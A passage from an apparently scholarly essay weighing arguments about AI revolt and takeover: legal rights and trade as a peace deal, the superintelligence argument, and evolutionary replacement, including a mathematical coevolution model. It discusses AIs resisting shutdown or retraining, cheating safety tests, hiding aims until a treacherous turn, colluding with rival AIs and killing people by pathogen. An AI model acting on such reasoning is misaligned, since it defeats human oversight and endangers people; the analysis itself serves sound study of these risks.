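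They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but none of these trading partners could copy themselves or learn to do all of the other side's work, as AI systems might.

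### Would people have anything to sell?

The peace lasts only while people have something that AIs want. At first people would have computers and other resources to sell, but AIs would eventually buy whatever they valued more than people did. After that, people would have to sell their labour.

Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to become better than people at every useful task eventually, but they think people might still find work because of comparative advantage. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500, so she hires Betty. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, if doing the job itself would use chips that could be finding primes. The better it became at finding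 primes, the more of them it would give up by using its chips for anything else.

This works only if the AI is short of something that people can live without, such as AI chips. People do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI short of energy would do better to maintain its own servers, seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Interviewing Salib in *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan (2025) pointed out that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to live on. For example, Alice wouldn't hire Betty if Betty needed $600 to survive the day. Filan also suggested that explaining a job to a person might take an AI more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen. This is a serious gap in the model's argument for peace, which requires people to survive from one trade to the next.

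Filan also asked what would happen if both sides could foresee a time when AIs no longer needed people. People would want to strike before then, the AIs would want to strike before the people did, and war might start at once. Salib said he was "medium worried". He said that nobody can easily predict when trade will stop being worthwhile, and that strong countries usually trade with weak ones. The United States could seize Guatemala's resources, for example, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead. That comparison is a little too comforting, since Americans who wanted to invade Guatemala would also face opposition from other Americans.

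If peace depends on nobody knowing when trade will end, research into when it will end could be dangerous. Filan joked that people would have to study it without telling the AIs what they found. Salib suggested using the early years of trade to make the later ones safer, for instance by giving an AI rights only if it accepted limits on further AI progress.

### Could the rights make things worse?

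An AI could spend its earnings on chips or weapons until it was strong enough to attack safely. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger in this case, because people would face a stronger enemy later. They reply that without rights, a moderately powerful AI would attack anyway, so rights would at least delay the war and might prevent it.

This reply assumes that the first table is right and that war is otherwise almost certain. Someone who thinks owners could safely control such an AI for several years would see granting it rights as giving up those years of control.

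Salib and Goldstein would also attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and could require them to report how they use their computing power. Punishment would then work, because an AI that owns property and expects to keep trading has something to lose. They would not give AIs a right to reproduce, to improve themselves or to keep everything private. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

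Other legal scholars have considered whether giving AIs rights would rule out an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts already resolve conflicts between people's rights and could do the same between people and AIs. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it. For the AI in Salib and Goldstein's model, a short pause would do little harm, but a permanent one would be as bad as deletion. Their argument doesn't require a perfect off-switch, since one that worked some of the time would still make an attack risky.

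Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late. People could still control weak AIs that had rights, and people would give up some profit by paying for work they could have taken for free. That cost would make their intention to cooperate more believable.

They think the best objection is that people might be unable to withdraw the rights. They answer that if AIs did something frightening, people would unite to override the rights. But this answer makes the rights less credible, because a peaceful AI would know that it could lose everything over what some other AI did. And if the rights helped AIs displace people gradually, there might never be a frightening event to unite anyone.

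It is also unclear when an AI would qualify for rights. Filan pointed out that AIs gain their abilities gradually during training, so one might earn rights before its training was finished and then refuse further training. Salib said he hadn't thought much about this. He acknowledged that safety tests can recreate the original problem, because an AI that expects its owners to shut it down if it fails has a reason to resist or cheat.

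LaBossiere's point that companies build AI to own its labour is also a problem for this proposal, because few companies would pay to build an AI that could leave. Salib suggested that the AI could owe its maker a share of its revenue until the investors had earned a fixed return.

The model also treats each side as a single player. This may be reasonable for AIs, since many copies of one system with the same goals could act as one, but it is less reasonable for people. A company could profit by seizing its AI's earnings while everyone else shared the risk of war, so peace would depend on courts ruling against the company, and on other countries doing the same. Salib told Filan that the model's simplifications, including its two players, would all be false in the real world.

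### What the model shows about revolt

We can't use the model to estimate how likely a revolt is, because its payoffs are assumptions, not measurements. But it does show that AIs could turn on people even if software can't hold a grudge, solely because they are legally property and their owners can switch them off.

Such an AI has no grievance in the ordinary sense. Lighter work or kinder words wouldn't change its choice, whereas legal rights might.

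The argument stops working for a superintelligence that needs nothing from people. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40 per cent from a war, which leaves 20 per cent to bargain over. If the AI instead has a 99 per cent chance of winning, it can expect about 79 per cent and people less than 1 per cent. There is still 20 per cent to bargain over, but people are in a much weaker position. If the AI is sure to win and the war would destroy nothing, it can take everything, and people have nothing better to offer. If it has no use for their labour either, trade gives it no reason to spare them. Salib and Goldstein write that people would die at the hands of AIs this powerful whether or not the AIs had been granted rights.

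*Against Coercion* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes giving AIs legal personhood and permanent ownership of their own weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how an AI behaves) and the computers they need. It argues that even a superintelligence would have reasons to stay loyal to this arrangement, partly because it would gain protection from other AIs. Several superintelligences might well want that protection, but they could make the agreement among themselves and leave people out.

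## The argument that one superintelligence would kill everyone

Trade and legal rights can keep the peace between people and AI only while each side has something the other wants. An older argument holds that the first superintelligence would soon need nothing from people and would kill them all without any resentment.

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the first step of this argument in 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the 20th century. He was hopeful about it and wrote that human survival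 depended on building one early, but he added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that without special precautions even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a more general form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took the argument to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Problem*, published the same year by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, makes much the same case in a shorter form.

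The argument has five steps, and a robot rebellion would differ at each of them.

| Step | Superintelligence | Robot rebellion |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | One AI quickly becomes far more capable than people | The robots need numbers and important jobs, not superior intelligence |
| Goals | Its goals leave out human welfare | Their goals concern their own treatment or status |
| Instrumental goals | It wants survival and resources as means to something else | They want freedom or power for themselves |
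| Lead | It hides its aims until nobody can stop it | They have to recruit one another, and they have reasons to announce demands |
| People | It kills them because they are in the way, or as a by-product | They fight people over an arrangement that people could change |

### A rapid gain in ability

MIRI expects AI to surpass humans quickly because this has already happened in narrower fields. In three days, the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human. Computers also lack some of the brain's limits. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

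*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues from trends instead. The computing power behind the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and improvements made after the main training added roughly another threefold gain. Together these amount to a gain of more than 30-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. Once AI systems do as much research as people, total research effort would therefore grow much faster. The paper forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

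Newport objects in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* that nobody knows how to get from current AI to a system that could build cutting-edge AI by itself. He cites coding models that struggle with anything beyond simple demonstrations. That evidence is out of date, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. People still direct the research, so the loop Good described still depends on them, but it is much closer to running without them than Newport assumed.

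A harder objection is that each improvement may be more difficult to find than the last. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) acknowledge this in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts much less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. AI research needs experiments too, and they compete with other uses for the same chips. So the gain could take years, which would give rivals time to catch up.

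The danger may exist even without an intelligence explosion. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a Cold Takes blog post, argues that AIs about as capable as people could come to outnumber humans and control more resources. The AIs would then have the advantage if they worked together.

### Goals that leave people out

Omohundro and Bostrom mostly imagined an AI whose designers had written down its goal. The danger was that the designers would choose the wrong one. Bostrom's examples include an AI whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, which he thinks would be easier to build than one with human values.

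MIRI thinks developers are now in a worse position, because they can't write the goal at all. They train a neural network until it behaves well, without knowing what goal it has acquired. MIRI compares this to human evolution, which favoured whatever helped people to reproduce. People ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. An AI trained to give helpful answers might likewise acquire a goal that only coincided with helpful answers during training. With much more power, it could pursue that goal in ways that help nobody.

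Some researchers doubt that a superintelligence would fail to care about human values such as not killing everyone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell making this objection. Bostrom's reply is the orthogonality thesis, introduced in the discussion of willing servants. Under this thesis, an AI could understand human values and still have no wish to act on them.

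But that thesis only covers which minds are possible, not which ones training tends to produce. An AI that learns from human writing might pick up some human concern for others. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect, because developers check their results and try again, which evolution never did. MIRI answers that developers can only check an AI that has no real chance of taking over. The first AI with such a chance would be the first true test, and a failure might kill everyone. This is a good reason to distrust the checks, but it doesn't show that the AI would fail.

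### Why almost any goal could lead to conflict

Omohundro's chess robot shows how an innocent goal could turn dangerous. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he explains that the robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone who tries to unplug it, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. It would also resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to rob banks.

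Defenders of the argument largely agree with the common objection that the urge to dominate evolved in animals that compete for status, and that nothing in training would give an AI the same urge. Yudkowsky and colleagues call it science fiction to imagine a "robot rebellion" in which AIs resent their low rank as a primate might. Bostrom dislikes even Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a feeling. People have no drive to fill out their tax returns, but they do it to stay out of trouble. An AI could similarly take over the world as a means to some other goal.

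I think a stronger objection is that power may be useful for almost any goal and still not be worth what an AI would have to do to get it. Most people could use more money, but few rob banks, partly because they might get caught and partly because they care about other things. An AI with a modest goal might also stop once it had achieved it.

Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount them repeatedly, becoming slightly more certain of the total each time. It would do this only if it could get the resources without giving up anything it cared about, and if no level of certainty was enough to make it stop.

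MIRI would reply that companies want AIs that can finish long, difficult projects, and that such AIs have to find ways around obstacles. Its example is Stockfish, a chess program that makes a new plan whenever its opponent spoils the old one. This explains why a useful AI would be persistent during a task, but not why it would care about anything after the task was over.

The risk of getting caught matters too. A weak AI that robbed a bank would probably lose everything, whereas an AI that nobody could stop would risk very little. So the argument from instrumental goals becomes much stronger if the AI also has a decisive lead.

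### A decisive lead over all rivals

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, use Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which an AI has when its technology and other strengths would allow it to dominate the world completely.

To explain how an AI could get that far ahead, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think 10,000 times faster than people. Each week, they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI expects them to win a war for the same reason a modern army would beat a medieval one.

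MIRI admits that thinking is only part of research, so faster thinking wouldn't speed up research by the same factor, just as a car that went a hundred times faster wouldn't make a shopping trip a hundred times faster. But a fast thinker could rely on careful planning and simulation, as designers of space probes do, because real tests are so slow. It could also favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which work faster than anything on a human scale. How much time this would save is uncertain, because simulations are only as accurate as the measurements they are based on.

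If progress is gradual, several companies might have AIs of similar ability, none of which could defeat all the others. One of the safeguards Barrett and Baum list is "AI enforcement", in which some AIs prevent another from gaining a decisive lead. Bostrom also concedes that powerful rivals would complicate his reasoning in ways nobody fully understands.

However, rivals might not protect people for long. An AI that was briefly ahead would have a reason to strike before the others caught up. Rivals could also join forces, as AI agents did without permission in the July 2026 intrusion covered later. In one scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, a social media AI realizes that people might switch it off. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a more general AI, and the two AIs take control of the internet together. Because the two AIs act on a single plan, they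 count as one system by the second sorting question. If the rivals never cooperated, people could still lose their place through competition, which the next section covers.

### Secrecy in place of demands

The robots in *R.U.R.* publish a manifesto because they need other robots to join them. A superintelligence that could win alone would not need to recruit anyone, and a warning would only help its opponents, so it would wait before making the treacherous turn described earlier. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI, for example, would cooperate with people until killing them would produce more digits of pi.

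This makes the argument hard to test. If well-treated workers stay peaceful for years, that is decent evidence that they have no serious grievance. But if we expect a superintelligence to behave well until it can win, we can learn little from its good behaviour. We should be suspicious of a theory that fits both good and bad behaviour. Researchers can check one of its predictions, though: weaker AIs should sometimes try to deceive people and do it badly. MIRI cites two cases from 2024 in which evaluators found models scheming clumsily, and later experiments on shutdown and replacement test the idea further.

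Treating the AI kindly would not help, because rest and respect would not advance a goal such as computing digits of pi. Offering it resources might work if it could still lose. Omohundro thinks that a very poor AI might accept payment to change its goals, and that a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. But an AI with a decisive lead would have no reason to trade, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. MIRI gives the precedent of horses, which people turned into glue once cars had replaced them for transport and left a surplus.

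An AI that people could no longer switch off would still have a reason to kill them, because they might build a second superintelligence with different goals. People might also die as a by-product of the AI's other activities. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagine an AI that harvests all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy and has better uses for it than keeping people alive. MIRI adds that machines that rapidly built more machines could make the Earth too hot or too polluted for life within months.

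### Why a pathogen and not an army of robots

The robot armies common in films would be a poor choice for an attacker that relies on secrecy. Building one requires mines and factories, and governments would see the robots coming. A pathogen reproduces by itself, could spread before anyone recognized it as an attack, and leaves machines unharmed. MIRI thinks people underestimate how quickly anything that keeps doubling can go from undetectable to everywhere. After 33 doublings, one becomes more than eight billion.

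An AI could attack infrastructure, since cities can't last long without electricity, water and food deliveries. But the AI would need electricity too, so it would first have to protect its own supply or secure another one.

Killing everyone would still be difficult. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation argues that it would be harder than many people believe. Even a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive, some in remote places. The usual reply is that the AI wouldn't have to kill everyone at once, because scattered survivors couldn't stop it from building whatever it wanted, and its industry might kill them later.

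### What the AI would still need

An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon stop working. Power stations would fail, chips would wear out, and nobody would mine the materials for new ones. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, debate when this will change. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. She guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs.

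Cotra thinks self-sufficiency will more likely than not arrive within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics for years, thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that it will arrive within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Cotra thinks that humanoid robots aren't very useful yet because their software isn't good enough, and that this could change quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also a serious problem. He argues that human hands have a fine sense of touch and heal when injured, whereas a robot that goes back to the factory for repairs every week isn't worth having. Delivery robots that worked well six years ago have spread much more slowly than he expected.

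Lee also asks what would happen if everybody in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who know how to run one particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this kind of work because it is so profitable. She also thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI might skip humanoid robots and invent some other technology, perhaps partly biological.

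The AI might not have to replace every human worker. It could direct a small workforce through cameras and earpieces, and Cotra worries that if a few thousand people were enough, an AI could coerce them or find volunteers. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because people have to be on site to deal with problems such as a robot getting stuck at a mine in Chile.

These bottlenecks are a strong objection to the idea that a superintelligence would kill everyone soon after its creation, but a weaker one to the argument as a whole, because the AI could cooperate for decades while people built the robots and factories that would replace them. People would gladly do so because the robots would be useful. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, the ruling AIs keep the survivors of a war comfortable and entertained while secretly building an economy that can run without them, and then harvest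 them for materials.

Waiting is risky for the AI, since engineers might discover its goals or replace it with a newer model. An AI that made a mistake, or whose goal didn't require it to last long, might also attack before it could keep itself running without people. The attack could still kill everyone, even though the AI would then stop running too.

### When people give the order

Much less has to go wrong if people decide to kill and an AI helps them. The AI doesn't need goals of its own or the ability to outwit everyone. It also doesn't have to run the world afterwards if the killers expect to survive or don't care whether they do. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give its users. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

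Critch and Tsimerman describe two routes besides the robotics company at war with its government. In the first, rival states put huge fleets of drones in charge of their borders and program them to retaliate whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. Leaders who want to look tough tighten the rules. One violation triggers an attack, which crosses another line, and the machines go on fighting as the people die. In the second, a small group wants everyone dead and rehearses the attack in a detailed simulation of the world until the plan works. Some members want to punish humanity for past atrocities, and others want to give AI a fresh start without humans. Because the hatred in this version is between people, treating the AI better would not prevent the attack.

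Few people want to kill everyone, and most of those who do lack the skill. Swoboda and colleagues warn that AI could supply it by giving many more people expert knowledge about dangerous weapons. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that this has already begun. Safety assessors often assume that making a biological weapon takes hands-on knowledge that a novice can't get from a computer, an assumption Brent and McKelvey think is falsely reassuring. If they are right, the danger from people using AI is much more immediate than the danger from a superintelligence, though an attack by a small group would be more likely to kill many people than everyone.

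The people who control a superintelligence could use it to take over, and a more capable AI makes this danger worse even if it is perfectly obedient. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore lists this danger separately from a takeover by the AI.

### How likely do researchers think it is?

MIRI's leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has said he would tell governments that there is a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but in 2024 he said he actually thought the risk was over 50 per cent. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, said in 2023 that the probability was between 10 and 90 per cent.

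Barrett and Baum's model shows how demanding MIRI's estimate is. In the model, a catastrophe requires six conditions:

1. It is possible for an AI to improve itself into a superintelligence.
2. Somebody builds an AI that can do so.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

For all six to hold with a probability of 90 per cent, each would need a probability of about 98 per cent on average, given the ones before it. That isn't impossible, because the conditions are related. A superintelligent AI would probably also be good at escaping containment and hard to deter. But an average of 98 per cent leaves very little room for doubt about the AI's goals, where the argument seems least certain. A review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security,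 similarly calls the central thesis unproven because nobody can yet say how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists.

The best-known survey of researchers produced much lower estimates than MIRI's. Grace, Stewart and colleagues published it in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, using responses collected in 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of about 16 per cent. The median was also 5 per cent when the question was limited to the next 100 years.

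Besides a superintelligence killing everyone, both questions cover people using AI to kill and a gradual loss of power in which nobody dies. A third version was limited to the same outcome caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This excludes people who kill with an obedient AI, so its probability should be no higher than that of the general question. The median answer was 10 per cent, twice the median for the general question. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many didn't have a settled number in mind.

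## The argument that AI would replace people through competition

The argument for evolutionary replacement starts with many AI systems of similar ability, all competing for customers, computers and electricity. It doesn't depend on one AI getting far enough ahead of its rivals to kill everyone, which many people doubt could happen.

Samuel Butler made an early version of the argument in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he wrote that people were creating their own successors. He argued that machines changed over the generations as animals did, except that usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. The bulky clocks of the thirteenth century had led to the watch, for example, and watches might one day replace clocks entirely.

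Butler thought people would end up in roughly the position of horses and dogs, and he expected the machines to treat them kindly. Machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, so losing people would hurt them at least as much as losing farm animals would hurt people. But he saw that this dependence might end once machines could reproduce by themselves, which people would help them to do out of self-interest. The half-joking letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine and adds that if readers think this impossible, they are already enslaved.

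### How selection could apply to AI

Natural selection can occur without DNA, as long as there is variation, inheritance and different rates of copying. These three conditions come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems would meet all three.

AI systems vary because companies build different models and customers adapt them to different jobs. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and training methods, even when they train a new model from scratch. Some systems end up with more copies than others because customers buy more of them, rivals imitate them and companies run them on more computers.

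Small differences can have large effects over many generations. Suppose 1 per cent of AI systems work without waiting for human approval, and this lets them spread 10 per cent faster than the rest in each generation. They would outnumber the others after about 49 generations, or about twelve years if a generation lasted three months.

But these conditions also apply to many harmless things, such as web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example. Internet Explorer lost its users and died out, and Microsoft now builds its browser on the technology behind Chrome. Whether selection among AI systems is dangerous depends on which traits help them spread.

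### Why Hendrycks expected selfish AI

Hendrycks expected competition to favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he meant behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. A cuckoo is selfish in this sense when it lays its eggs in another bird's nest. He wrote that an AI is also selfish when it takes over a task and leaves someone without a job.

His argument begins with companies that hand more and more decisions to AI. At first people check the AI's work carefully. After months without a mistake, the checks look like a waste of money, so the companies drop them. They then give the AI vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. A company that refuses loses business to competitors that make these changes.

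The limits that companies put on their AI would also weaken. If a careful firm tells its AI not to break the law and a less careful firm tells its AI not to get caught, the second AI has all the options of the first and can also break the law when that would be useful. Hendrycks thought AIs with more options would generally do better and that other firms would copy them. AIs that deceived people, gained power or avoided deactivation would spread for similar reasons.

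Hendrycks wrote before AI agents were in wide use, and much of his argument was speculative. The weakest step is the claim that having more options gives an AI an advantage. An AI that is willing to break the law has an advantage only if the gains exceed the losses from fines, lawsuits and departing customers. Most firms prefer an honest accountant, even though a dishonest one has more options. So the argument depends on who selects the AIs and how much they can see of what the AIs do.

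### The reply that AI is more like a dog than a wolf

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that this makes selfishness likely. Dog breeding also meets the conditions but has produced many meek and obedient animals, because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from having puppies. Blind selection produces selfish creatures, but when someone with foresight does the selecting, the result depends on what that person wants.

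Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated by this standard, since people decide which systems to develop, release and retire. They point out that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with small changes. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, which weakens this contrast with natural reproduction, but people still decide which models to release.

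Boudry and Friederich also argue that market competition doesn't have to make a technology more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about crashes and governments regulated the industry. Nuclear power became safer too. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor, which can fail in only a limited number of well-understood ways. Developers also understand AI systems less well than engineers understand aeroplanes, but breeders produced gentle dogs without knowing anything about DNA.

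Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, supports the reply with a different argument. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it dies, and natural selection has given it drives, such as thirst and fear, that help it do so. A language model doesn't have to maintain itself. It produces answers for people and takes its goals from their prompts. Heylighen concludes that it has no motive of its own to survive or dominate, and that it absorbs human values along with human knowledge because it learns from human writing.

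Heylighen also rejects the argument from instrumental goals. He argues that no computer could work out all the consequences of its actions, so no AI could pursue a single goal as relentlessly as the argument assumes. This goes too far, because an AI doesn't need to work out every consequence to notice that it can't finish a task after someone switches it off. Heylighen's account of where drives come from is more convincing, but it describes AI that hasn't yet gone through a long period of selection, and Hendrycks was worried about what such a period would produce.

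### When the reply would fail

The comparison with dogs stops working if people lose control of how AI reproduces. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. For this to happen, AI systems would have to copy themselves without supervision, differ from one another in ways that their copies inherit, and compete for computers or money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would then be grave.

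Attempts to remove feral AI could make it harder to remove, because the copies that survived would be the ones best at hiding. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry compares this to bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics, and notes that people have eradicated only one human disease, smallpox. He was responding to a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, which distinguishes between AI that people breed and AI that evolves in an open environment. They warn that evolving AI could become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence, as viruses are dangerous without being intelligent. Boudry agrees that the question deserves more attention, but thinks feral AI is further away than they suggest.

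People could also keep control and still breed a dangerous AI. Boudry and Friederich give the example of an army that selects the AI best at killing. Such an AI would be domesticated in their sense, as fighting dogs are.

Breeders can also fail by misjudging what they are selecting. An AI that understood how people chose between systems could pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that an AI would already need to be selfish to have a reason to pretend, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair point about deliberate deception, but if evaluators prefer answers that merely look right, systems that produce such answers will spread whether or not any of them wants to survive.

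Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, distinguishes even more sharply between designed and evolved AI. He argues that a superintelligence built to maximize a score would eventually find a way to change how it was scored, set its score to infinity and stop doing anything. In his view, only an evolved superintelligence would put its own persistence above everything else, and it would replace people. He also suggests that protecting a designed AI's goal could be dangerous, because it would give the AI more time to start an evolutionary process. But an AI that judges every change by its present goal would have no reason to change how it is scored. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, would predict that it would win fewer games if it rewrote its score.

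The most serious problem with the comparison is that a perfectly tame AI could still replace people, just as willing servants who needed no wages could. Boudry and Friederich largely succeed in showing that selection needn't make AI selfish in the ordinary sense, but that doesn't protect people's jobs. Airline passengers insisted on safety because they would die in a crash. Customers who buy AI don't have the same reason to insist on protecting jobs, because they get the savings while other people lose their jobs.

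### Could dependence keep AI helpful?

Butler hoped that machines would treat people well because the machines needed them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, which Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote in November 2026, models this idea mathematically. They found that dependence isn't enough. If helping people makes the whole human population richer, every AI lineage benefits, including those that never helped. A helpful lineage bears a burden that its rivals avoid, so it falls behind unless people give something extra to the AIs that help them.

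The model divides each lineage into many small instances that use equal amounts of computing power. In each cycle of training and deployment, an aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people, while a self-directed instance uses all of its resources to make more copies. Here, "aligned" refers only to an instance's behavior, regardless of its goals.

Instances in a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can make them all fail at once. This happens in each cycle with probability p. People then restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so they restore both kinds equally often if s is 0.5 and always restore aligned instances, never self-directed ones, if s is 1.

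The table shows the average number of copies each instance leaves for the next cycle. In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance leaves m copies. After a failure, people add H copies for each instance they restore, and the lineage restores A copies per instance by itself.

| | Normal cycle | Shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | m(1 − c) | sH + A |
| **Self-directed** | m | (1 − s)H + A |

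Helping people therefore works like insurance, with a cost in normal cycles and a benefit after a failure. If f is the share of a lineage's instances that are aligned, the lineage's average growth rate is:

p × log[f(sH + A) + (1 − f)((1 − s)H + A)] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − cf)]

The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next. A lineage that doubles nine times and then loses every copy ends up with nothing, however good its average looked. Over many cycles, selection favours the lineage with the highest growth rate, and when s is above 0.5 that lineage has this share of aligned instances:

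f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1)

If the result is below 0, no instances are aligned, and if it is above 1, they all are. The first term is the value of the insurance, which rises when failures are common and helping takes little effort. The next term subtracts for human mistakes, because self-directed instances sometimes get help without being aligned. The last term subtracts for the lineage's ability to restore itself, which makes human help less valuable.

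Setting f to zero gives two thresholds. Selection favours some alignment only if people direct their help accurately enough:

s > [(1 − p)c(1 + A/H) + p] / [(1 − p)c + 2p]

For any given accuracy, the lineage's ability to restore itself must also stay low enough compared with what people can do for it:

A/H < (2s − 1)p / [(1 − p)c] − (1 − s)

Even above the accuracy threshold, there may be too little alignment for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity makes the human population grow and self-directed activity makes it shrink. They write the human growth rate as g + L[fb − (1 − f)d], where g is growth without AI, b is the benefit of aligned activity and d is the harm from self-directed activity. L is AI's influence, which rises as AI becomes more abundant compared with people. If L can rise as far as a maximum value, Lmax, the population keeps growing at every level of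 AI influence only if:

f > (d − g/Lmax) / (b + d)

Nothing makes the share that is best for AI's growth match the share that people need, because the first depends on selection among AI lineages and the second on how AI affects people.

### A worked case

Suppose a shared failure occurs in 10 per cent of cycles and helping people uses 20 per cent of an instance's resources. People restore the right instances 80 per cent of the time, and the AI can't restore itself. The insurance term is 0.10/0.20, or 0.50. Human mistakes reduce this by 0.90 × 0.20/0.60, or 0.30, so selection favours a lineage in which 20 per cent of instances are aligned.

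In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, which uses these numbers, people need a share of 32 per cent. Selection provides 20 per cent, which helps but is not enough.

More accurate help would close the gap. With the other numbers unchanged, selection starts to favour alignment when people are right about 74 per cent of the time, but it doesn't favour enough alignment until they are right about 86 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, people could see AI systems helping them every day and still be heading for decline.

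In this simulation, people don't die out, because the AI still depends on them completely. As the number of people falls, they can restore fewer systems after each failure, so the AI population collapses. People then recover, and the cycle begins again. Butler was partly right, because the AI's dependence on people can save them from extinction even when it doesn't make the AI treat them well.

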